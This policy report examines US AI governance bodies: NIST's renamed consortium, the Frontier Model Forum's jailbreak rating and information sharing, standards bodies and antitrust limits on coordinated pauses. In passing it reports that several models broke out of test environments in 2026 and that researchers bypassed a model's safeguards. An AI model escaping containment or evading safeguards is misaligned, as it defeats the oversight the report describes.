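Smith (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, called the decision short-sighted. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, and she argued that this work was scientific, not ideological. Her objection is strongest where bias has a measurable effect. If a hiring model rejects equally qualified applicants from one group more often than from another, testers can count the rejections regardless of their politics. "Ideological bias" is harder to measure because people disagree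 about what a neutral answer would be.

NIST's public documents support the reported direction of the change. The 2023 notice listed 17 fields of expertise, and the 2026 joining page lists 11. The 2026 page omits seven of the original fields (AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, teamwork between people and AI, and methods for studying technology in its social setting) and adds one, security vulnerabilities.

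NIST presents the new direction as an expansion, but it also shortened the list of skills and dropped several subjects from it. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026 say that much of the earlier work will continue while the group concentrates more on measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". The legal notice from NIST (2026) attributes the change to a 2025 executive order by Trump and to the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST is an executive agency and has to follow the president's policy, so it had limited freedom to keep the old agenda.

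### The renamed consortium

The group became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on May 29, 2026, dropping "safety" from its name about a year after the institute did. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. New applicants now go through a vetting process, and foreign organizations may apply. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests little had happened before then.

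Six task groups do the work:

- Testing and evaluation: preliminary drafts of standards for checking that an AI system meets its requirements, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies
- Annotation: tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in an existing NIST program
- Measurement methods: gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation
- Bias and limitations: misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack
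- Documentation cards: standard templates describing datasets, models and tests
- Chemical and biological security: a group restarted from the original consortium

The list shows that some work continued after the word for it was dropped from the contract. Dangerous chemical and biological capabilities were a central concern of the old consortium, and they still have their own group. Another group still uses the word "bias", but it works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and aims to make language models reliable for intelligence analysts. It may find errors that also harm ordinary users, but finding unfair treatment in hiring or lending is not its stated purpose. None of the six groups is devoted to labeling synthetic content, which was one of the five areas in 2024.

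PolicyRisk's summary of the 2026 notice also describes separate research groups that NIST can form at its sole discretion for national-security work. An organization could therefore belong to the consortium without taking part in some of its most sensitive research.

The amended agreement restricts what members can say about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements and use a short statement written by NIST, which includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse their products. NIST tells them not to make other public statements about the consortium and threatens "appropriate action" if they do. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance.

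NIST has good reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but a ban on false claims of endorsement would have achieved that. As written, the rule could also restrict a nonprofit that wanted to report that NIST had ignored its objections, or that one company had written most of a draft. The nonprofit could still criticize the draft once NIST published it, but would have to ask NIST before telling the public how it was written.

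### Standards for AI agents

NIST is doing some of its most commercially important work outside the consortium. In February 2026 the center then called CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking travel, changing software or paying a bill. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to make sure that agents work securely, work with one another and are trusted enough to be widely adopted.

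ANSI (2026) lists three areas of NIST's work on AI agents. NIST will support industry in developing standards and help the United States lead in international standards bodies. It will encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules that let one company's agent communicate with another's software. It will also research agent security and identity.

Companies have no obligations under the initiative. NIST asks them for information and advice through written requests, listening sessions and technical meetings. The center had already published a request for information on January 8, according to Akto, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Any company can respond without signing a CRADA. None of the consortium's six groups focuses on agents.

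The work on identity gives the clearest picture of what companies might eventually have to build. Akto interprets NIST's direction as an extension of the identity standards that businesses already use. An agent would identify itself as software, with its own credentials, instead of using those of the person it works for. Suppose an employee's agent deletes a customer database. If the agent had logged in as the employee, the records would show only the employee's name. If it had used its own credentials, the company could see that the agent did it and cut off its access without affecting the employee's account.

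Akto would profit if customers took agent security more seriously, and its interpretation predates any final standard. The approach would suit large software companies, which already sell identity systems they could adapt. It might also be the quickest way to make agents traceable, since businesses would not have to install an entirely new system.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the program's main page, promises "industry-led" standards and includes cementing American dominance in the technology among its goals. Those aims can conflict with security. A company hurrying to get its protocol adopted may leave difficult protections for a later version, and once thousands of products depend on a protocol, changing it is expensive. NIST can point out the missing protections but cannot make the company wait until they are added.

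### Does a broad membership prevent capture?

Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said at the December 2024 meeting that it was rare to see "such a broad swath" of companies, academics and civil society groups working together. Her remark reflects a common defense of the consortium, that its range of members prevents any single industry from shaping the guidance to suit itself. When Meta joined, the company's Nick Clegg similarly called cooperation essential for common standards.

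The six leading AI developers that joined at the launch made up less than 3% of the consortium's members. Banks, hospitals, retailers and farm equipment makers also joined. As customers, they want AI products that work and do not expose them to lawsuits, so they have good reasons to resist guidance that is too lenient on developers.

The number of members overstates the consortium's diversity, however. Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and the Frontier Model Forum, which Microsoft helped found, each have a seat. Companies and industry associations made up 59% of the members in 2024 and still do. The number of members also matters less because the group does not vote. If NIST takes up the best-developed proposal, a member with staff available to write one has an advantage over twenty members that only read it.

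Critics who say that only large companies can staff the groups have therefore identified a real problem. A developer with a large evaluation team could send someone to all six groups, while a nonprofit with four researchers might manage one. NIST's formalities add more work, though a company with a legal department will barely notice it. The organization's agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally, and a new team member must wait for a signed amendment before taking part.

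NIST also had little capacity to make up for weaker members by doing the work itself. The AI Safety Institute's first budget was small, and VentureBeat reported when the consortium launched that the institute's funding was uncertain. With few evaluators of its own, NIST had to rely on the members that could supply expertise, models and computing power.

Small organizations can also contribute, because they employ some of the best specialists in testing dangerous capabilities. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, for example, have been members since the launch. One experienced METR researcher could contribute more to a discussion of evaluation methods than a bank with 200,000 employees. The members most likely to go unheard are groups that represent consumers, workers or minorities and have no technical staff, and several of these are no longer listed as members.

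Both sides are guessing about who actually takes part in the consortium's work. NIST could easily find out, because its agreements already name every participant. It could publish how many people each member has in each task group, and which members drafted each document, without revealing trade secrets or dangerous test questions.

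## Consortia run by the companies

Companies choose the members, supply the money and oversee the staff of the consortia they run themselves. In NIST's consortium, by contrast, NIST decides what is published, however much the members contribute. Of the company-run consortia, the Frontier Model Forum focuses most on severe risks from advanced models. Others produce benchmarks, security guidance and technical specifications, and usually have looser membership rules.

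### How the Forum works

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum said in their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, that they wanted it to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its output and news. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the four founders, Amazon, and Meta as its six members when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

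The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum's policy is not to. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) therefore told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what the law lets companies share. Both ideas may be sensible, but they are hard to distinguish from advocacy because the Forum runs one of those channels.

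Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board. In late 2025, four of the six directors had job titles in policy or public affairs. Outsiders have no seat, although the Forum originally promised in *Our purpose* to establish an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. The Forum's *Our mission* now describes only an executive director and an operating board of members' representatives.

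The Frontier Model Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The money comes from members' fees, which averaged $500,000 per company in fiscal 2025, very little for businesses of this size. The Forum's total revenue that year was less than a third of the first budget of the government's AI Safety Institute. With so little money, the Forum has to rely on its members' own experts for much of the technical work.

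### Who can join

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders could therefore qualify. The Forum chose this definition over the narrower "state of the art" so that more companies could contribute, but it still had only six members two years after Amazon and Meta joined.

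The other criteria may deter more companies. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them
- show that it reviews models' safety throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment"
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties
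- take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years

The second of these connects testing to release, which neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord does. The connection is weak, because a company whose reviews have never delayed a release could still argue that they might. The criteria also set no date for checking whether existing members still meet them, even though several members have since weakened their promises to pause development.

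### The AI Safety Fund

The founders and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for outside research. The philanthropic donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund has $12 million in total. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025.

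One grant helped the nonprofit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The questions test whether a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, rather than whether it knows a fact. They come with original photographs and microscope images, and the test is available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. As of the annual report, it had not released them, pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

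These are useful tools that a single developer might have had little reason to build for its competitors. But the fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, originally managed it but announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over. The Forum, whose board consists entirely of developers' employees, now manages money for research into those developers' products. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research. It could reassure outsiders by letting an independent panel choose the recipients.

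### Sharing warnings between rivals

In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to share information about dangers and about ways around their safeguards. The Forum's members took 20 months to sign an agreement for doing so. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope. The agreement of March 2025 covers three kinds of information:

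| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks; "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model |
| Threats | People or groups trying to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to assist with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. The update does not give the number of warnings or an example of an attack that a warning prevented. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a public jailbreak collection would help attackers, but the Forum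 could publish counts without that risk.

Sharing is voluntary even for companies that have signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. A member has less reason to report an embarrassing weakness than a criminal group that is attacking everybody. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting, in which a company usually informs an authority within a set time of an incident. The agreement does not replace incident reporting. If a developer's model breaks out of a test environment, as several did in the summer of 2026, the agreement gives the developer a way to warn the other members but does not require it to warn anyone.

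An attacker who learns a new jailbreak can try it on any company's model, so a warning that reaches only six developers leaves the others exposed. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing warnings with nonmembers, beginning with other frontier developers.

### What the Forum publishes

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Four of the reports came out between April and August 2025 and cover the main parts of a developer's safety framework: assessing a model's capabilities, setting risk thresholds, reducing risks and having third parties assess the work. The fifth, from February 2026, applies the approach to cyberattacks.

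The briefs often deal with problems on which members have similar interests. One from March 2025 proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests. Developers would publish some results, show others only to trusted experts and withhold the most dangerous details. Another, from June 2026, divides the security of AI agents into the model, the software built around it, the environment where it runs and the outside tools it can use. Meserole told Congress that the last two parts suit conventional controls, which can limit the damage when the model behaves unpredictably.

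The consortia's guidance is practical and comes from people who run the systems. It is much less likely to include a recommendation that would seriously hurt a member, since each member has a seat on the board that oversees the work. Outside experts take part as advisers, but they have no vote and cannot appeal decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's biology group met every two months with specialists from inside and outside the companies, and the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes a similar mix.

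### How one document came about

The Forum's rating system for jailbreaks shows who gets to make changes, and when. Developers regularly discover ways around their safeguards, and these vary in severity. One jailbreak might get a model to repeat a well-known hacking tutorial, while another gets it to attack a hospital. Without a common scale, two companies can rate the same jailbreak very differently, and a security team can waste time on the harmless one.

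The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the first version of a framework that combines scores in four categories: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a web forum would score high for ease of use even if it unlocked little of value.

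Security experts at the member companies put the system together, according to Anthropic's Sarah Heck. Amazon and Google also said they had contributed. The announcement names no outside contributors. Once version 1.0 was out, outsiders could email comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum will then review the comments "in consultation with our members" and decide which to use.

An outside researcher could point out a mistake in the scoring or suggest another category, but only the Forum and its members can change the text. The Forum did not promise to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any. NIST also makes the final decision about its own guidance, but it answers to elected officials, while the Forum answers to the companies whose models are affected by the jailbreaks it rates.

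The Forum plans a good test of the system, which will check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. The scores will have little value if competent assessors often disagree, even if the members chose the categories carefully.

Such a system would have been useful in June, when Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the government withdrew the model. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which amounts to a low score for added capability, while David Sacks's description of a working cyber weapon implies a high one. With a common scale, both sides could have seen what they disagreed about, though they would still have needed a neutral scorer. The framework also does not specify a rating at which a developer should withdraw a model.

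### A channel to the White House

In December 2026, the Forum may have gained a role in carrying out the Accord. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that the White House task force would communicate with the signers through the Forum instead of through a separate channel for each company. The article appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology news site, and the claim still needs confirmation from the White House or the Forum.

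If it is right, the arrangement has an obvious problem, because the Forum's members are not the same companies as the Accord's signers:

| Company | Forum member, June 2026 | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | Yes |

Nvidia and SpaceX would receive messages about their own promises through an organization in which they have no vote. Amazon and Microsoft would help oversee this channel, although they did not sign the pact. Both buy chips from Nvidia and compete with other signers, so overseeing the channel might give them useful information about a rival's schedule or safety problems.

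The simplest solution would be for Nvidia and SpaceX to join the Forum. SpaceX might have trouble meeting the entry criteria, because reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a decision about release. Nvidia, which sells chips, would have to show that it also develops or deploys frontier models at scale. The Forum could also handle the Accord separately, with staff who serve all six signers equally and don't share any company's information with the board.

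The task force has only 120 days, and a single channel would save time because the Forum could collect common questions about auditors or board committees and get one answer for everyone. To check compliance, though, officials need to hear directly from each company about whether it has hired an auditor, since a joint reply could hide one that has not.

### Four consortia with other rules

The Forum is unusual in restricting membership to a handful of large developers. Four other bodies have wider participation and produce resources that developers can use directly in their products.

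| Body | Who pays and governs | Main output | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members pay fees; one board seat each | Safety guidance, threat sharing | Reports are public; threat sharing is private |
| MLCommons | Member organizations, with a board of directors | Benchmarks for speed and safety | Published results; some test prompts stay hidden |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Corporate sponsors; the largest sit on the governing board | Security guidance and tools | Nonmembers can contribute on the code-sharing site GitHub |
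| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity | Member organizations, with a steering committee | A specification for recording where media came from | Anyone can read and use the specification |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Paying members in several tiers; a governing board controls the budget | Open-source software and protocols for agents | Anyone can use the code and propose changes |

MLCommons began with MLPerf, a widely used set of tests for how fast computers train and run AI models. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that sends a model thousands of prompts about 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, child exploitation and suicide. The benchmark grades the answers on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. The grades give business customers a simple way to compare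 chatbots. However, the first version used only single prompts, so a high grade did not show how a model would behave in a long conversation or while operating other software.

The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organization. Its founding sponsors included Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It works on security questions, such as how a company can verify where a downloaded model came from. Google later contributed material from its own security framework. An open project can depend on a large sponsor in this way for its first draft. That draft usually determines which problems people discuss, even though others can change the text.

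The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity is more directly connected to the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised ways of identifying AI-generated images and audio. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in 2021. Its specification attaches a signed record to a file, which can show, for example, that an image came from a particular AI model and that someone later cropped it. Changing the record invalidates the signature. OpenAI and Adobe have both added such records to images from their generators. The method works well for people who want to prove where a picture came from, but much less well against deception, because anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot.

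The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside data and tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block, a payments company, contributed an agent called goose. Developers had already widely adopted Anthropic's protocol, so the foundation mainly gave competitors a reason to trust that Anthropic would not change it to suit itself. The foundation's governing board handles the budget and recruits members, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into the code.

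Developers have reasons to adopt a popular protocol or file format even if nobody asks them to, because it makes their products compatible with others that use it. The Forum's guidance does not offer this benefit. A company that follows it may have to spend more on testing or release a model later, and customers may not notice the difference.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. A company that loses a private case normally pays three times the damage it caused.

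A common test for biological risk would normally fall under antitrust law's rule of reason, because each developer can still decide what to build, what to charge and when to release it. But an agreement among developers not to launch a new model before June would limit output, and customers would lose the benefit of competition.

A promise by all the developers not to release any model that fails the common test would be a harder case. A court could see it as a safety standard or as an agreement to delay releases, with the test as a technical excuse. The decision would depend largely on whether the test measured a real danger, whether smaller companies could afford to take it, and whether a less restrictive arrangement would have protected the public as well.

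Good intentions do not by themselves make an agreement among competitors legal under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument, although they could try to argue that a temporary technical precaution differs from a permanent ban on bidding.

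Companies that cooperate on safety can also use the arrangement to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. Such an agreement would have meant that no carmaker had to fear a rival offering a cleaner car first. The companies settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly delay an expensive safeguard by agreeing that none of them would adopt it until all were ready.

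### What the research law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, but it does not exempt companies from antitrust law. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must apply the rule of reason to projects the Act covers. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. The notice must identify the partners and describe the project's aims.

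This would suit six developers that wanted to build a better test for dangerous capabilities. It would do little for a slowdown, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute their own products, with some exceptions for what the venture itself produces. The Act also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the project does not reasonably require.

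In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards organizations. To qualify, an organization must develop standards through an open and balanced process with appeals, much as Circular A-119 requires. An organization in which six competitors control the board would have trouble meeting that test. The protection covers only the organization, so companies that misuse a standards committee can still face triple damages.

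The Forum's threat sharing is probably easiest to defend when a member warns others about a particular jailbreak or attacker. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for exchanging certain cyber threat information, although the law has an expiry date. Warnings about new capabilities are harder to defend. If a developer tells its rivals that an unreleased model can design dangerous proteins, it may also reveal how advanced its next product is and roughly when to expect it. The Forum says its procedures ensure antitrust compliance, but Meserole's request for clearer guidance suggests that companies are still unsure how much they can share.

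### Could developers slow down together?

A developer can delay its own model for any reason, and it can announce that it will pause if its competitors do, as some companies' safety policies now provide. It risks violating antitrust law when it exchanges assurances with competitors. A court can infer an agreement from private messages and the companies' similar conduct, even if nobody signed anything. The Federal Trade Commission has also treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when the other company did not accept.

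Approval from the White House would not remove this danger. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead the task force, so one of the two federal antitrust enforcers would probably know about any agreement made there. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' informal approval did not give oil companies immunity for fixing prices. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, as could a smaller developer that the agreement kept out of the market.

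Companies have safer options. They can ask Congress together to require a pause, because the courts protect competitors' joint efforts to persuade the government. They can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favorable letter would reassure them about the department's intentions, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

The strongest existing protection against antitrust claims is probably Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The president would have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness, and the attorney general would have to find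 that an agreement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

Applying that procedure to AI releases would be new, and a court might doubt that Congress intended it for keeping products off the market, since it is usually used to increase supply. A new law would provide a more secure legal basis. Without one, even developers that want a coordinated pause have good reason to be cautious, and those that don't can use the legal uncertainty as an excuse.

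## Formal standards bodies and the legal force of voluntary standards

Participants in formal standards bodies have the right to vote, to receive a response to their comments and to appeal, rights they lack in a company-run consortium. The process can take years, and the resulting standard is voluntary, but legislatures, regulators and courts can give it legal force.

### The committees

ANSI, a private nonprofit, represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and accredits the American bodies that write standards. One of these, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), runs the US committee on AI. Organizations buy INCITS memberships from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, according to NIST's *International Committee for Informational Technology Standards (INCITS)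 Membership*.

The international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is part of the joint technical committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO dates the subcommittee to 2017 and lists ANSI as its secretariat, which organizes meetings and circulates drafts. The secretariat must set aside its national position, so the role gives Americans more influence over schedules than over content. The subcommittee had published 45 standards by April 2026, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

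SC 42 votes by country, so a company that wants to change a draft can persuade the US committee to adopt its view or have an employee join the working group that writes the text. Working group members officially act in a personal capacity, though their employers usually pay for their time.

### From proposal to publication

The procedure in ISO/IEC (2026) has six main stages. "Participating members" are the countries that have committed to work on a committee's projects and vote on them.

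| Stage | What happens | Time and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another eligible group proposes a project | 12 weeks by default; two-thirds of participating members voting, with at least five supplying experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Until the experts reach consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks; consensus |
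| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks; same thresholds as at enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

Smaller committees need experts from only four countries. ISO/IEC (2024) has a supplement of procedures specific to the joint committee, so some details may differ for AI.

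The committee must respond to every comment it receives, which neither NIST's consortium nor the Frontier Model Forum promises to do. But its leaders decide whether it has reached consensus. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition from an important group, but if they fail, they can go ahead and the opponents can appeal.

The votes and the comment period take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting the time to write and revise the text. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee gets a single extension of up to a year. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so a standard that prescribed particular tests for advanced models could be out of date by the time it is published.

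Committees can skip some steps. If a draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. To meet an urgent market need, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. The committee can also adopt a document that an outside organization has already published, so one of the Forum's technical reports could in principle become an international document with far less scrutiny than a full standard receives.

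### How a ballot can fail with 80% support

Suppose that national bodies vote on a draft AI standard at the enquiry stage as follows:

| | Yes | No, with technical reasons | No, without reasons | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Other national bodies | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Abstentions do not count, and neither do "no" votes without technical comments. That leaves 30 votes from participating members. Of these, 24 are in favor, which is 80% and above the required two-thirds. But 12 of the 40 votes from all national bodies, or 30%, are against. The limit is 25%, so the draft fails.

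If the committee revised the text and won over two opponents, 10 of the 40 votes would be negative and the draft would just pass. A fairly small group of countries can therefore force changes, but only if they give technical reasons.

In September 2007, the joint committee rejected Office Open XML, a document format that Microsoft had developed. The vote used the fast-track procedure, which is for standards that already exist. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that 75% of participating members were then in favor and 14% of all votes were negative, which was enough to pass.

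### Who decides how the United States votes

The American AI committee makes recommendations, and the INCITS Executive Board decides how the United States votes on most final drafts. Each step needs a two-thirds vote under INCITS (2021). Only U.S.-based organizations directly affected by the work can vote on the American position.

Each organization has one vote. On the board, a company and any company it controls count as one organization, so Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub could not both vote there, although each has a seat in NIST's consortium.

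The rules on balance leave room for technology producers to dominate. Historically, no single interest category could make up more than a third of a body deciding on safety-related standards, or a majority for other standards. But INCITS has separate categories for companies that make hardware, companies that make software, and companies that make both, so technology producers could hold most of the seats without any one category exceeding its limit. The balance requirement also applies only to the board, not to the AI committee, which does the detailed technical work. INCITS tests for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

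INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* listed 42 participants in the AI committee in April 2024. Most were companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, John Deere and Visa. Five were federal bodies, among them NIST and the National Security Agency, and two were universities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative seems to have been the only participant concerned mainly with catastrophic risks. The list includes no labor union or well-known civil rights group, and it does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. It may be incomplete, because it also omits Google, although INCITS's *AI* names a Google employee as the committee's vice chair. The chair comes from CertientAI, a small company, and the other two officers come from Accenture and Microsoft.

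Any organization or individual can join by signing an agreement and paying the fees, according to INCITS's *Apply for Membership*. New members can vote after attending two meetings. For another of its committees, INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists a $2,500 fee for one category of member and lets any organization request a full or partial waiver. NIST paid about $50,800 for its 2026 membership, according to Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*. Its planned package for 2027 includes a board seat and nine technical committees.

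Those fees are trivial for a large developer, and a nonprofit could probably afford to join one committee. The greater burden is providing an expert who has time to read drafts, attend meetings and write comments for up to three years. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, found that participation in AI standards is skewed and that civil society groups and small firms are among those at a disadvantage.

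### Zero drafts

NIST uses "zero drafts" to try to involve people who would not join a standards committee. It asks for suggestions, chooses a topic, publishes a short concept paper, collects comments and uses them to write a full draft. It then revises the draft and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Anyone can comment by email without paying a fee or attending a meeting.

The approach is also meant to save time, because a committee that starts with a thorough draft may agree sooner. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* presents speed and a wider range of expertise as the two needs people had repeatedly raised with NIST. These needs tend to conflict, since consulting more people takes longer.

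The pilot has two topics: documentation for models and datasets, and a general framework for testing. NIST announced it in March 2025 but did not publish the first full draft, on documentation, until July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gave September 16 as the deadline for comments. The testing draft was still an outline. Sixteen months to a first draft is slow for a project meant to speed up standard-setting, although the committee may make up some of that time later.

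Large developers use this open channel too. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum drew on its members' technical expertise to comment on the testing outline. A small organization can submit comments on the same terms. But once NIST hands over its draft, the standards body can change anything in it, and people who contributed only by email have no vote on those changes. They would have to join the committee to keep a provision they care about.

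### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organization uses to develop or use AI responsibly. The organization must:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society
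- choose controls to reduce those risks, and justify leaving out any of the 38 controls in the standard's annex
- audit the system internally, have senior managers review it and correct any failures

An outside auditor can then certify the organization. Schellman, whose chief executive criticized the Accord's vague terms for auditors, certified Anthropic in January 2025.

Certification shows that a company has a working process, not that its models are safe. A company that sells a hiring model, for example, must assess whether the model could harm applicants and record what it will do about it. But the standard sets no limit on differences in rejection rates between groups, and no level of hacking or biological capability at which a developer must hold back a model.

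The standard could still give auditors under the Accord requirements that the developer did not write, including internal audits and management reviews. But auditors would need other criteria to judge whether a frontier model's safeguards are strong enough.

INCITS has started work on such criteria. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a project in June to develop a framework on the "unique risks" of frontier AI, such as helping people create cyber or biological threats. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum endorsed the project in the announcement. Because this would be an American standard, the AI committee and the Executive Board vote on it, and ANSI gives final approval. The public can comment in between. The standard would not bind developers, but nonmembers of the Forum can vote in the process, unlike with the Forum's own reports.

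### Laws that refer to a standard

A legislature can give a standard legal force by naming it in a statute. Colorado did this in 2024, in a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The law required companies using these systems to have a risk management program and listed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether the program was reasonable.

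It also gave companies a defense if they had found and fixed the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A certificate alone would not have protected a company that ignored evidence of discrimination.

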